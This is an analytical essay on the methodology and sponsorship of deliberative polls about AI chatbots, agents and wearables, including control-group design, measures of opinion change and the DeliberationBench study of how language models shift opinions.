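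The loss depends on the size of the rooms and on how similar the changes within each room are:

increase in the standard error = √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Let m be the number of people in a room and ρ (rho) the share of the variation in opinion changes that lies between rooms. Gelauff and colleagues record 166 rooms for the 2023 poll, an average of 1,545 ÷ 166 = 9.3 analyzed participants per room. If ρ is 0.05, the factor √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) is √(1 + 8.3 × 0.05) = 1.19, so the standard error of the participants' average change is 19% larger than the one a t-test uses. If ρ is 0.10, it is 35% larger.

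The control group's standard error doesn't grow, because its members weren't put in rooms. So with ρ at 0.05, the error on the difference between the groups grows by only 7% to 10%, depending on the country, which would turn a p-value of 0.04 into about 0.06. Some of the 20 effects that reach only the 5% level would no longer be significant, while the largest would hardly be affected. The lab knows who sat in which room, so it could estimate ρ from its own data. The calculation is more complicated if people change rooms between sessions, but their answers still aren't independent.

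The plenary sessions create a similar problem on a larger scale. All participants in a country hear the same experts, and in 2023 the panel was international. If one expert was unusually persuasive about privacy, she may have moved opinion in all four countries. The standard error doesn't include this risk, no matter how many people take part. Only repeating the poll with different experts would reveal such an effect.

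### The event or the discussion

Even a perfect comparison with people who stayed at home measures only the effect of the whole event, so it can't show which part changed participants' opinions. The change could come from the briefing, the small-group discussions or the experts, or from trying a chatbot because the invitation had made someone curious.

If the briefing causes most of the change in opinion, a company could send it to 20,000 people and skip the discussion, but not if hearing from other people matters. The Finnish experiment can't separate the two effects, because everyone in it received the same briefing and also took part in a discussion.

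One way to separate the effects of each stage is to survey the same people between stages. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) uses data from a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors at Shin-Kori. The organizers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day deliberative session. Among people who chose a side, 57.0% favored resuming construction in the first of these surveys, 59.3% in the second and 59.2% in the third.

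On that measure, the small net change came before the three-day session. But the percentages leave out undecided people, so they can't show whether discussion helped anyone decide. They also wouldn't show switches between sides that cancelled out. The news can also change between stages, so this design still needs a control group that answers every survey.

Organizers could assign some volunteers to an information-only group, which receives the briefing and videos but doesn't attend the event. Comparing this group with the ordinary control group shows the effect of information, while comparing it with the participants shows the added effect of discussion and experts. But fewer people may read a briefing if nobody expects them to discuss it, so what looks like an effect of discussion in the second comparison could come from participants being better prepared.

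In the Norwegian experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, which had 224 people in 27 rooms, two groups discussed different topics and each served as the other's control. Everyone had to be willing to spend the same hours on the same platform, so neither group should lose many more people than the other. Gelauff and colleagues note that this design rules out self-selection effects specific to the platform. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes an experiment that used the same principle to study how language models influence opinion. More than 4,000 Americans discussed a policy topic with one of six models, while a control group talked with a model about travel.

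| Comparison group | What the comparison measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People who stay at home | The whole event | Participants drop out much more often |
| People who receive only the briefing | Discussion and experts | They may read less carefully |
| The same people, surveyed between stages | Each stage in turn | Outside events can affect any stage |
| People who deliberate on another topic | Briefing, discussion and experts on this topic | One discussion may affect opinions on the other topic |

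The best design for an AI poll may combine two of these. For example, everyone would read a briefing on both memory and romance. Half of the rooms would then discuss memory and the other half romance, and everyone would answer questions on both. Since all participants would have the same information and attend for the same length of time, a difference between the two halves in their ratings for memory would come from discussing it. Each room would also have twice as long to discuss its proposal. If discussing romance makes people more suspicious of chatbots in general, the comparison will underestimate the effect, so organizers should also keep a small group at home.

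Any of these designs needs a large sample to find small effects. The 2023 results suggest that individual changes vary by about 3 points on the 0 to 10 scale. To reliably detect a difference of 0.5 points, organizers would need almost 600 people in each group, and for 0.3 points about 1,600, before accounting for the grouping of participants into rooms. A poll in one country is usually too small for this, but several countries could run the same experiment and pool the results.

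Treating every change in a deliberative poll as the product of good reasoning is risky. *DeliberationBench* compares the influence of language models with opinion changes from four American deliberative polls, which had 2,460 participants in all. According to the Cosmos Institute post, the comparison assumes that those changes come mainly from influences such as new information, reflection and discussion. In the 2023 American results, only four of the 36 effects were significant after researchers subtracted the control group's changes, so the results are weak support for that assumption unless this subtraction is made first.

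### What the lab publishes about other results

The 2023 comparison covers the proposals but not the more general findings that got much of the attention. Chang and colleagues report that positive views of AI rose in every country, and they attribute the increase in chatbot use to the deliberations, but they give no matching figures for the control group. Chatbots were spreading quickly in late 2023, so some people in the control group must also have tried one between the surveys.

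The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that the 2024 poll on AI agents had 887 participants and a control group of 1,033 people. The control group's main stated purpose was to show that changes after deliberation resulted from the event. CDDRL adds that the two groups were balanced on demographics and attitudes toward AI. But the summaries of the poll describe only how participants' opinions changed. Positive views of AI rose by 11.5 points among participants in Nigeria and 1.1 points among those in South Africa. If, for example, they also rose by 8 points in the Nigerian control group and not at all in the South African one, subtracting the control groups' changes would remove most of the difference between the countries. Serban's figures for India also don't show whether the participants or the control group had more dropouts.

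The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on the American wearables participants describes the control group as a way to isolate changes caused by the event, but it compares the groups only before the event. The groups differed then on two proposals, both about letting the AI assistant decide how people may use the glasses, with the control group about 0.8 points more favorable to each. The report gives neither the control group's size nor its answers to the second survey, so readers cannot calculate any of the event's effects.

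The 2023 control groups provide a rough substitute. None of their average ratings moved by more than 0.58 points on any proposal in any country. In the wearables poll, American support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose by 1.30 points, from 6.53 to 7.83, and support for having no rules in public fell by 1.04. Changes that large are unlikely to have happened without the event. But participants' agreement that AI glasses would help them do what they need to do in daily life rose by only 0.41, and a control group could have moved that far.

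Neither the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, in its announcement of the Industry-Wide Forum, nor Meta, on its web page, mentions a control group. Both describe what participants preferred at the end, which doesn't require one, but a claim that deliberation made people more open to AI agents would. For the wearables poll, the lab has already collected the answers it would need to test such claims, and could publish them in a table like the one from 2023.

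## Telling reasoned change from conformity and noise

Suppose participants' average rating for letting a chatbot remember past conversations rises from 5 to 6, while the control group's stays at 5. The event probably changed opinions, but the averages don't show how or why. Everyone may have moved up one point, or a fifth of participants may have jumped from 2 to 7 while nobody else moved. Those who moved may have heard a good argument, followed the rest of the room, or clicked a number at random because they were tired.

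The experiment behind *DeliberationBench* shows how much an average can hide. Conversations with language models moved Americans' average opinions in broadly the same directions as deliberative polls on the same proposals had. But the standard deviation of opinions grew by 0.10 to 0.11 points in the conversations and shrank by 0.13 in the polls. (The growth did not differ significantly from that in the experiment's control group.)

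### Three measures of how people changed

Goyal and colleagues calculate three measures of change for each question, using only people who gave a number in both surveys.

The change in variance shows whether opinions moved closer together or further apart:

change in variance = (variance after − variance before) ÷ variance before × 100%

Stance softening shows whether people with high ratings came down and people with low ratings went up:

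stance softening = −(correlation between a person's first rating and their change)

Regression to the mean alone produces a lot of softening. If everyone answered both surveys completely at random, the measure would be 0.71.

Opinion mixing shows whether people changed places. For every possible pair of people, the researchers check whether the one with the higher rating in the first survey still has the higher rating in the second. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), summarizes the result:

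τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

τ is 1 if nobody changes places and 0 if as many pairs of people reverse their order as keep it, so a lower τ means more mixing. To break ties, Goyal and colleagues add the same tiny random number to both of a person's ratings, so two people who give identical ratings in both surveys don't count as having swapped.

The table shows five people whose average rises by one point in two different ways.

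| Person | Before | After, if everyone moves in parallel | After, if ranks are reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Chloe | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Dev | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Emma | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Average | 4.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Variance | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

Five people make ten pairs. When everyone moves in parallel, all ten keep their order:

τ = (10 − 0) ÷ 10 = 1

In the last column, four pairs swap: Ana and Ben, Ana and Dev, Chloe and Dev, and Chloe and Emma. The other six keep their order:

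τ = (6 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.2

The average and variance are the same in both cases, so only τ shows the difference. If all five had moved halfway toward the average, the variance would have fallen by 75%, but τ would still be 1. Goyal and colleagues consider that pattern consistent with social conformity, while they think reshuffling suggests that people genuinely reconsidered.

### What happened in 2022 and 2023

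Goyal and colleagues applied the measures to 71 questions from the 2022 poll on virtual worlds and 44 from the 2023 poll on chatbots. The table gives the median across questions for each measure.

| | 2022, participants | 2022, control group | 2023, participants | 2023, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
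| Change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance grew | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| Stance softening | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.526 |

Participants had a lower τ than the control group on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. The difference was consistent but small. In 2022, the participants' τ of 0.248 means about 62 of every 100 pairs kept their order, compared with 65 in the control group. In 2023 the figures were 66 and 69. Deliberation therefore reordered only two or three more pairs in every 100 than answering the survey twice did.

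The control groups' opinions converged on nearly every question, although nobody had briefed them or brought them together. Answering a survey can affect how people answer it later, which survey researchers call panel conditioning. Participants' opinions converged on some questions and diverged on others. In 2022 their variance fell by a median of 4.0%, less than in the control group, though an organizer might report the fall as a growing consensus.

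Participants also softened their stances slightly more than the control group did, but this adds little to the finding on τ because reshuffling automatically raises the softening measure. In the last column of the five-person table, the measure is 0.60, although opinions are as spread out as before. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the lower τ alone would raise softening by about 0.03 in 2022 and 0.04 in 2023. Goyal and colleagues found median differences of 0.019 in 2022 and 0.048 in 2023.

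### Reshuffling without reasoning

Careless answers also reshuffle ranks. If a share q of participants fill in the second survey at random and the rest behave exactly like the control group, then:

participants' τ = (1 − q)² × control group's τ

With q at 8%, this gives 0.25 for 2022 and 0.33 for 2023, almost exactly the values Goyal and colleagues observed. A small number of tired people at the end of a long event could produce the whole difference. The consistency across questions doesn't rule this out, because the same careless people would have answered all of them.

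Goyal and colleagues use the control group to account for pairs that reverse at random. This corrects for carelessness that is equally common in both groups, but not for any extra carelessness among participants. Some evidence suggests participants were not careless. In 2023, for example, their "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9%, while the control group's hardly changed. But someone who clicks at random also gives fewer "no opinion" answers. Organizers could find out by repeating a few questions, slightly reworded, later in the second survey. If participants answer the repeated questions at least as consistently as the control group does, their lower τ reflects real changes of opinion.

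Pooling countries creates another problem. Goyal and colleagues rank all participants in a single list, so if all Brazilians moved down and all Spaniards moved up, many of them would swap places even though nobody had changed rank within their own country. In 2023, about 75% of the pairs consisted of people from different countries. With 32 samples of equal size, a rough approximation of 2022, the share would be 97%. Goyal and colleagues give no results by country and don't discuss how pooling affects τ.

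Differences between countries can explain only a small part of the drop in τ in 2023. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 3 points, the countries' average changes would need a standard deviation of about 1.5 points to produce the whole drop, but these changes were rarely more than a point apart. The 2022 poll had far more countries, so national differences could have mattered more there.

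Pooling rooms is a more serious problem, because it can make conformity look like reconsideration. Suppose three people in one room start at 2, 5 and 8, and all move up two points to agree with a confident speaker. In another room, three start at 3, 6 and 9, and all move down three points for the same reason. Nobody changes rank within either room, yet τ for all six people is only 0.33. A low τ is therefore evidence against everyone drifting toward one common view, but not against each room following its own leader. At most about 3% of the pairs in 2023 had ever shared a room, so τ mostly compares people from different rooms.

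The lab could calculate τ within each room and average the results, then do the same for random groups of the same size drawn from the control group. It could also check whether opinions converged within rooms while the rooms' averages moved apart, the pattern local conformity would produce.

### What people said before opinions moved

Goyal and colleagues studied why opinions change using *Shaping Our Future*, a 2021 poll of young Americans on electoral reform, climate and economic policy. It had 617 participants with complete surveys, in 116 groups. Language models coded 6,232 statements as opposing the proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2), and scored each statement from 1 to 5 for justification and novelty.

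The support people voiced in a room strongly predicted how the room's average opinion changed. When the average statement was one unit more supportive, the room's rating rose by 1.60 points more, after adjusting for initial opinion, number of statements and proposal. This figure rose to about 2.07 where justification scores were one point higher. Novelty made no significant difference.

These findings are observational, because the poll had no control group and did not randomly assign some rooms to hear better reasons. Participants may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then voiced their new opinions in the room. To check this, Goyal and colleagues looked at people who said nothing about a proposal, on average 28.4% of the room. Their opinions also moved toward what the others said, by 1.19 points per unit of support, and again more strongly where the statements were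 better justified. This makes it less likely that the speakers' earlier changes of mind explain the whole result, but the silent participants who moved toward the room's opinion may have been conforming.

The link with justification is better evidence of reasoning, because someone who only wants to fit in has less need for reasons. However, the models gave high justification scores to statements that included "examples or anecdotes", so a story about a cousin who lost her job could score higher than a careful argument without an example. The result may therefore show that people are persuaded by stories rather than by good reasons.

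Goyal and colleagues advise moderators to encourage reason-giving over new information, but their results don't support that preference. Their estimate for new information is so imprecise that the true effect could be almost as large as the estimated effect of reason-giving, and the two estimates do not differ significantly.

Participants may also defer to people with higher social status. Kim tested this by analyzing 9,810 speeches from the same event. Men, white participants and the more educated spoke in ways closer to the traditional standards of deliberation, but their opinions did not necessarily sway the others. Most participants were students from a convenience sample, so differences in status may have mattered less than they would among a country's adults.

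Some evidence also links changes of opinion to particular beliefs. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin and colleagues, 2025) examines the 2021 American poll on climate and energy. People who became more worried about the climate, or more convinced that warming is harmful and caused by humans, also became more favorable to climate action. This relationship was stronger among participants than in the control group. But the same surveys measured both beliefs and policy views, so it is hard to tell whether the beliefs changed first.

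In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) test reasoning more directly with their Deliberative Reason Index, which is based on the idea that two people who agree about the considerations behind a decision should also tend to agree about what to do. For example, two people who both put privacy first should give similar ratings to proposals about a chatbot's memory. The index rose in the vast majority of the 19 forums they analyzed, and rose most where organizers had helped the group establish norms of deliberation. To use it in an AI poll, the lab would have to ask participants how much each consideration matters to them, as well as how they rate the proposals.

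### Group polarization and the wish to fit in

Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned. Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, calls this group polarization and gives two main causes. People want to keep their standing in the group and their self-image, so they adjust to what the others seem to think. And a group that leans one way mostly hears arguments for that side. Confidential questionnaires reduce the pressure to conform, but Sunstein notes that opinions also shift this way when researchers poll people anonymously after the discussion.

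Sunstein found no systematic polarization in Fishkin's early polls and suggested four reasons: participants don't vote as a group, a moderator keeps the discussion open, the groups are diverse, and the briefing gives arguments for both sides. Later evidence supports his finding. In 21 deliberative polls on other subjects, small groups moved toward the nearer end of the scale in only about 45% of cases. Jachimowicz and Puppe expected like-minded groups to move to extremes in a laboratory game about dividing money, but found that deliberation moderated preferences (*Deliberation in group decisions*).

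Diversity is the hardest of these safeguards to guarantee in an international poll, because a national sample can start out lopsided. More than three-quarters of the Nigerians in the 2024 poll were positive about AI before they deliberated. With random assignment to rooms of ten, about three in ten rooms would have had at most one person who didn't share that view. Group polarization could explain why positive views rose much more in Nigeria and the three other countries that started out enthusiastic than in South Africa. But in the 2023 poll, Brazil started highest and rose least, though a ceiling effect may have limited the increase. National averages can't show whether groups polarized, because polarization happens inside rooms. The lab could check whether rooms that initially leaned toward AI moved further in its favor than evenly divided rooms in the same country.

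Sunstein also points out that a balanced briefing can itself move opinion. If 80% of people support a proposal and the briefing gives equally good arguments on both sides, the majority will probably shrink toward 50%. This didn't happen to every popular proposal in 2023. Americans, for example, became even more favorable to letting chatbots use past conversations if users can access and delete the history. When a large majority does shrink, organizers should consider whether the opponents' case was as strong as the briefing made it look.

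### What remains after a year

If people changed their minds for good reasons, one might expect the change to last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, tested this with 523 American voters who had deliberated in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The researchers combined participants' ratings of the 26 proposals that most divided Democrats and Republicans into one score. This score changed considerably over the weekend, but ten months later it had moved much of the way back. When participants were compared with a control group, the effect on these opinions seemed to have disappeared.

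Other effects did last. A year after the event, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. They also followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth hearing. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* reports that participants in the climate and energy poll who considered climate important were more likely to want a Democratic Congress a year later, a link that was absent in the control group. That follow-up analysis concerned voting and the issue's importance, so it doesn't show whether ratings of individual climate proposals lasted.

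Fishkin and colleagues argue that a deliberative poll still serves its purpose if participants later return to their earlier opinions. They say the poll is meant to show what people think while the arguments are fresh, and that afterward people forget some of the arguments and go back to their usual news and friends. This is a fair reply if participants forgot their reasons. But opinions would also return if participants had only been conforming to the group, since that pressure ends when they go home.

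A follow-up survey could help separate these explanations. The published results of the AI polls cover only the surveys before and after the event, so the lab would need to contact participants and the control group again, perhaps six months later. It could show a random half of each group the original arguments for and against each proposal before asking for new ratings. If rereading the arguments returned participants to the opinions they held after the event, and reading them had no similar effect on the control group, the participants had probably forgotten their reasons. If rereading made no difference, something about the group setting had probably changed their opinions.

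## What company sponsors decide and how results are used

Participants may reason well about the proposals, but they don't choose them and have no say in what happens to their ratings. In the AI polls, the companies and the Stanford lab choose the proposals together, and the companies alone decide what to do with the ratings.

### Four ways to influence a poll

A sponsor could bias a poll through its choice of countries, questions or briefing materials, or through how it releases the results, even if it never alters an answer.

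| Decision | Safeguard | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | The lab can report each country separately | Which countries took part, but not which ones the sponsor considered and dropped |
| Questions | The lab directs the design, and Meta publishes its criteria for topics | The wording of the proposals for 2023 and for wearables, but not rejected drafts |
| Briefing | An advisory committee vets it | The names of some reviewers, but not what they asked to change |
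| Publication | The lab releases the reports | Whether the figures are complete and agree with each other |

Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 poll. In its overview of the forums, Meta mentions recruiting in "target countries" but doesn't explain how it picks them. The choice can greatly change the headline result. Of the nine countries that the lab polled in 2023 and 2024, the two most favorable to AI after deliberation (Nigeria and Turkey) averaged 88%, and the two least favorable (the United States and Germany) averaged 58%. The lab can keep the choice of countries from misleading readers by publishing each country's figures. A company could also list every country where it plans to sell a product and let the lab choose from the list at random.

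Meta considers a topic suitable if it is significant, difficult and broad. A topic is difficult if it involves real dilemmas or if people are likely to disagree about it. Requiring difficulty is a sensible way to use participants' weekend, but it excludes questions that nearly everyone would answer the same way. If 95% of people would object to a company selling recordings from their glasses, the topic wouldn't count as difficult, even if a company is doing it. Outside reviewers could correct for this if they had the right to add one proposal to each topic.

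Meta also says that it develops the educational materials with the lab and outside experts, so the vetting committee reviews materials that the sponsor helped write. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that in the 2025 wearables poll, 50.9% of Indian participants agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, compared with 20% of American participants.

Some of this gap probably reflects a habit of agreeing. The survey had five statements about who, if anyone, should set rules for AI glasses in public. The average Indian participant supported 2.9 of them and the average American 1.7, although several contradict each other. Translation may also matter, because the usual Hindi verb for "influence", *prabhāvit karnā*, can also mean to impress, and 93.3% of Indian participants found the event valuable. But the lab shouldn't dismiss the answer on these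 grounds without asking people what they meant.

Meta says the lab releases the final report of each forum. Meta doesn't say whether it sees drafts or can ask for changes or a delay. The lab could answer these questions by publishing the relevant clause of its contract.

### What the wearables reports contain

In June 2026 the lab published a separate report on each country. The table shows the share of each group that, after deliberating, supported each answer to the question of who should decide how people use AI glasses.

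| Who should decide | Public, India | Public, US | Work or school, India | Work or school, US | Private, India | Private, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People themselves | 71.4% | 67.9% | 61.0% | 49.4% | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| The workplace or school | – | – | 79.6% | 80.4% | – | – |
| Governments | 74.1% | 38.9% | 70.5% | 36.0% | 47.3% | 15.2% |
| Companies | 53.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% | 34.1% | 42.4% | 15.2% |
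| The AI assistant | 50.0% | 19.6% | 48.7% | 18.7% | 41.5% | 16.0% |
| Nobody (no rules) | 37.0% | 24.3% | 36.8% | 17.4% | 47.1% | 45.4% |

The two publics agree on workplaces and schools, and on leaving private use to the individual. They disagree most about governments. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* reports that Indians slightly preferred that governments decide the rules for use in public. Support for governments was only 2.7 percentage points higher than support for individuals, and the average ratings were 7.0 and 6.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At least 45% of Indian participants must have supported both options. Before deliberating, Indians rated individuals at 7.4 and governments at 6.5, so the discussion seems to have removed a clear preference for leaving the choice to the wearer.

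Publishing full tables lets readers catch mistakes. The Indian report's text gives support after deliberation for glasses that decide on their own what to record as 29.4%, but its table gives 39.4%. The table must be right, because only that figure makes the answers add up to 100%. Anyone who relied on the text would think support had fallen by 23 points instead of 13.

Some results are missing. Both reports' introductions list data sharing, the subject on which Meta has most at stake, among those participants considered, but neither report has a section on it. Answers to two of the questions on it appear only in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's table of differences between urban, suburban and rural Americans. Weighting the three groups by size gives an average of about 4.2 for sharing financial data in return for help with money or taxes, and about 5.3 for sharing preferences in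 return for personalized recommendations. If participants used the usual 0-to-10 scale, Americans leaned against the first and were divided on the second.

The lab probably wasn't hiding these answers, since it printed two of them, but a reader can't rule out that the others were less convenient. Conversely, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's press release announces two findings for which neither national report gives a figure: a preference for culturally tailored wearables and broad support for agents that respond to emotional cues. A complete list of the survey questions, with the averages for each country, would take a few pages and remove both doubts.

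### Six companies and one forum

Six companies sponsored the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025. The first four were Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. Stanford's *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents* later announced the other two. The lab said it expected the forum to help the companies improve "product market fit", build trust and legitimacy with users, and develop common standards.

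The forum had 503 participants in India and the United States, and outside reviewers had checked its briefing. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta give similar accounts of the results. The right-hand column below lists some decisions a designer would still have to make.

| What participants preferred | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks | Whether renewing a prescription counts as low-risk |
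| Final approval before an agent completes a risky medical or financial task | Whether one approval can cover a month of payments, and up to what amount |
| To know when they are dealing with an AI agent | Whether an agent must also identify itself to the restaurant it calls |
| Agents that adapt to their culture by asking about norms | How often to ask, and whether to store an answer that reveals someone's religion |

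As an example of the last preference, participants wanted an agent ordering food for a dinner in India to ask whether the guests eat beef or pork rather than guess from the host's location or language. A wrong guess might offend, though a user who has to explain her religion to every new agent may eventually find guessing appealing.

Neither account includes percentages or results for individual countries, so readers can't tell from these accounts alone whether 55% or 90% of Indians wanted final approval, or whether the two countries differed on medical tasks. The lab invites readers to contact its associate director, Alice Siu, for a full briefing, while Meta refers them to a Stanford report. Gelauff and colleagues also cite an "Overall Summary" of the forum. The lab had promised to make the findings public and discuss them in webinars. A list of preferences only partly meets that promise,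 particularly since the same lab published detailed national figures from the wearables poll held in the same month.

A survey by one of the reviewers supports the finding on approval. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, more than a thousand people from around the world answered questions about agents without deliberating. About eight in ten preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, even if this makes them slower. The two methods gave similar results, but they weren't independent, because the Collective Intelligence Project developed the survey in close partnership with the forum and its findings fed into the forum's preparation. The nonprofit therefore advised the project, supplied evidence and reviewed the briefing. Its expertise is useful in each role, but a reviewer with no other part in the project would be a better check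 on the organizers.

### Whether six sponsors are better than one

PayPal would presumably like people to trust agents with payments, and DoorDash would like people to trust them with food orders. But all six companies gain if people adopt agents, so the other five have reason to object when one proposes a question that suits only itself, but not when the question helps them all.

A simple model separates the two effects:

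slant of the poll = c + (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₆) ÷ 6

Here c is the slant that all the sponsors share, and each s is one company's own slant. Suppose each company's own slant typically moves a rating by 0.6 points in one direction or the other, independently of the rest. The average of six is then typically 0.6 ÷ √6, or about 0.24 points. A shared slant of 0.3 points stays at 0.3 regardless of the number of sponsors. The model also assumes that the companies have equal influence. The lab's announcements leave out how much each company paid and who had the final say on the questions, and Meta already had three years of experience with these polls when the others joined.

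Final approval is an example of a rule all six can accept. It costs little to build, and if a payment goes wrong, the company can point out that the user approved it. Automatic refunds are harder for them to accept. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, three-quarters of respondents thought automatic refunds for financial mistakes by AI were very important, and nearly half wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps. The published accounts of the forum mention neither subject. The forum may not have covered them, or the results may have gone only into the full briefing.

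Adding a consumer association or an insurer as a sponsor might help with this if it could put its own proposals on the agenda, but adding a seventh technology company would not. One clear advantage of having several sponsors is that the lab depends less on any one of them for its next project, so it can more easily refuse a request.

### The dispute over company-run polls

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines why Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned deliberative projects, what remit each company gave participants and what came of the projects. It compares the projects with one another and with the wider aims of deliberative democracy. Those aims are a demanding standard for a poll whose sponsor is free to decide how, or whether, to use the results.

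Critics can also object that such projects make regulation look less urgent. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* notes that OpenAI described its efforts as a complement to government regulation rather than a substitute, and that Meta said something similar about its 2022 poll. The article raises the question of whether the trend should excite or worry people, at a time when governments were scrutinizing the industry more closely. A company that sincerely wants both public deliberation and regulation could show it by sending its poll results to regulators and supporting rules that match them.

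The argument for company polls is that the alternative is usually no public involvement at all. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) calls Meta's forums and a similar project by Anthropic initial steps in a promising direction. It also argues that democratizing AI requires democratic governance, especially for decisions that affect society as a whole. On this view, a company poll is worth having as practice for stronger forms of public involvement.

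Siu, one of the organizers, largely agrees. In September 2025, Siu wrote in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that press reports about Meta's internal guidelines for AI were a reminder that a small group often sets the rules in private. By then Meta had held two polls on AI with Siu's lab. Siu thinks deliberation helps companies find questions their own staff would miss, but that "voluntary experiments aren't enough", and wants policymakers to create incentives for deliberation.

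Both sides could accept most of this. They disagree about whether an early, weak form of public influence tends to grow or to become an excuse for going no further. The best evidence would be a case in which a company did something it didn't want to do because a poll favored it.

### What companies did with the results

The companies' own statements describe the following uses.

| Poll | Use |
|---|---|
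| Virtual worlds, 2022 | Meta says the poll played a direct role in adding "mute assist", an automatic speech-detection tool, to those it offers creators of public worlds on Horizon, its virtual-reality platform |
| AI chatbots, 2023 | Meta's teams "have been reviewing these findings" to help plan future work |
| AI agents, Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | Cohere's chief AI officer says the results underscore the importance of the company's existing priorities of security, privacy and safeguards |
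| AI wearables, 2025 | Meta's product teams receive briefings |

Only the first entry names a change to a product. The poll plausibly contributed to it, since the 2022 participants were discussing harassment in virtual worlds. But an outsider can't trace the change to the poll from Meta's overview, which omits which proposal led to it, when Meta made the decision, and what Meta would have done without the poll. The company may have already been planning the tool and found the poll a useful argument for it.

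Meta made its statement about the 2023 findings when it released them, too early for much to have happened. It has since promised to publish updates on how each forum influences its decisions, but its overview of all the forums, updated in June 2026, still gives mute assist as the only example of such influence. Meta explains that the forums often deal with long-term questions and may influence several decisions over time. That is reasonable, but Meta itself requires topics to be broader than a single product, and this breadth makes it harder for anyone to show that the company ignored the results.

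The wearables results have also been used in marketing. In June 2026 they were the subject of a session at AWE USA, a trade show for augmented and virtual reality. AWE's *Accelerating Adoption for AI Wearables* (2026) promised insights into what people want from the devices and what reservations they have about privacy and control. There is nothing improper about this, and products that people want are likely to suit them better. But the session's title implies that slow adoption is a problem to solve, while many of the American participants might have thought it was the right outcome.

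A company could make its use of a poll much easier to trace by depositing its product team's written plans for each proposal with the lab before the event. Suppose the plans cover 20 proposals and a majority of participants disagrees with five of the plans. If the company then changes three of those, the poll probably influenced it, and it can explain publicly why it kept the other two. If the majority agreed with all 20 plans, the company could fairly say that the public supports its plans, but not that the public changed them.

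Outsiders can check some of what companies do in response to the results. More than 80% of participants in both countries wanted AI glasses to record only on command, and anyone who buys a pair can test whether they do. Users can also check a chatbot's settings to see whether memory is on by default. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether a company trains models on what the glasses record, so a promise about that needs an independent audit.

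### Judging chatbots by the polls

Published results can also be useful outside the sponsoring companies. *DeliberationBench* uses such results to assess how language models influence people's opinions. If talking to a model moves opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll did, the benchmark counts this as some evidence that the influence is benign. This method assumes that deliberation is a legitimate way to change opinions, but it doesn't require deciding which opinions are correct.

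The benchmark has 65 proposals on 12 topics. Thirty-six of the proposals come from the American part of Meta's 2023 poll on chatbots, and the other 29 come from three polls on taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and voting. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans from the survey platform Prolific rated the proposals on one topic before and after talking to a model from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta or DeepSeek. About three-quarters discussed their topic, for ten minutes on average, and the rest discussed travel.

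About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals and 0.94 on the political ones, counting movement in either direction. These figures include the random variation that appears whenever people answer twice. More importantly, proposals that gained support on average in the polls also tended to gain it in the conversations, for both the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01) and the political ones (p = 0.02).

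Among people who talked about travel, the researchers found no such association (p = 0.26 and p = 0.46). They conclude that discussing the topic caused the similarity. That is likely, but the travel group was only a third as large, so its noisier averages would have made an association harder to detect. Directly testing whether the two groups' associations differ would be more convincing.

The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but hardly changed in the conversations (+0.03). This may be because a model tells people what they want to hear more often than a stranger with opposing views would, though the experiment didn't test this explanation. The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants found some much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

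The benchmark borrows from Meta's poll, so it also inherits the sponsor's choices. If the 2023 briefing left out a good argument, a model that mentions it could push users away from the poll's result and look worse for it. One of the six models, Llama 4 Scout, is Meta's own, so the company helped create the standard for judging itself and its competitors. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that no briefing is free of bias. They advise against training models to match the polls and would rather investigate each large divergence, especially where it benefits the model's developer.

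All of the data are American, and the standard may not carry over to other countries. In the 2023 poll, Brazilians became less supportive, and Spaniards more supportive, of having chatbots draw on international organizations despite local disagreement after deliberating. A model that increased support for this proposal would match deliberation in Spain and contradict it in Brazil. Researchers could test this now for chatbots, because the lab published the Brazilian, German and Spanish ratings for the same proposals. They can't test it for AI agents until the lab publishes national figures from the Industry-Wide Forum.
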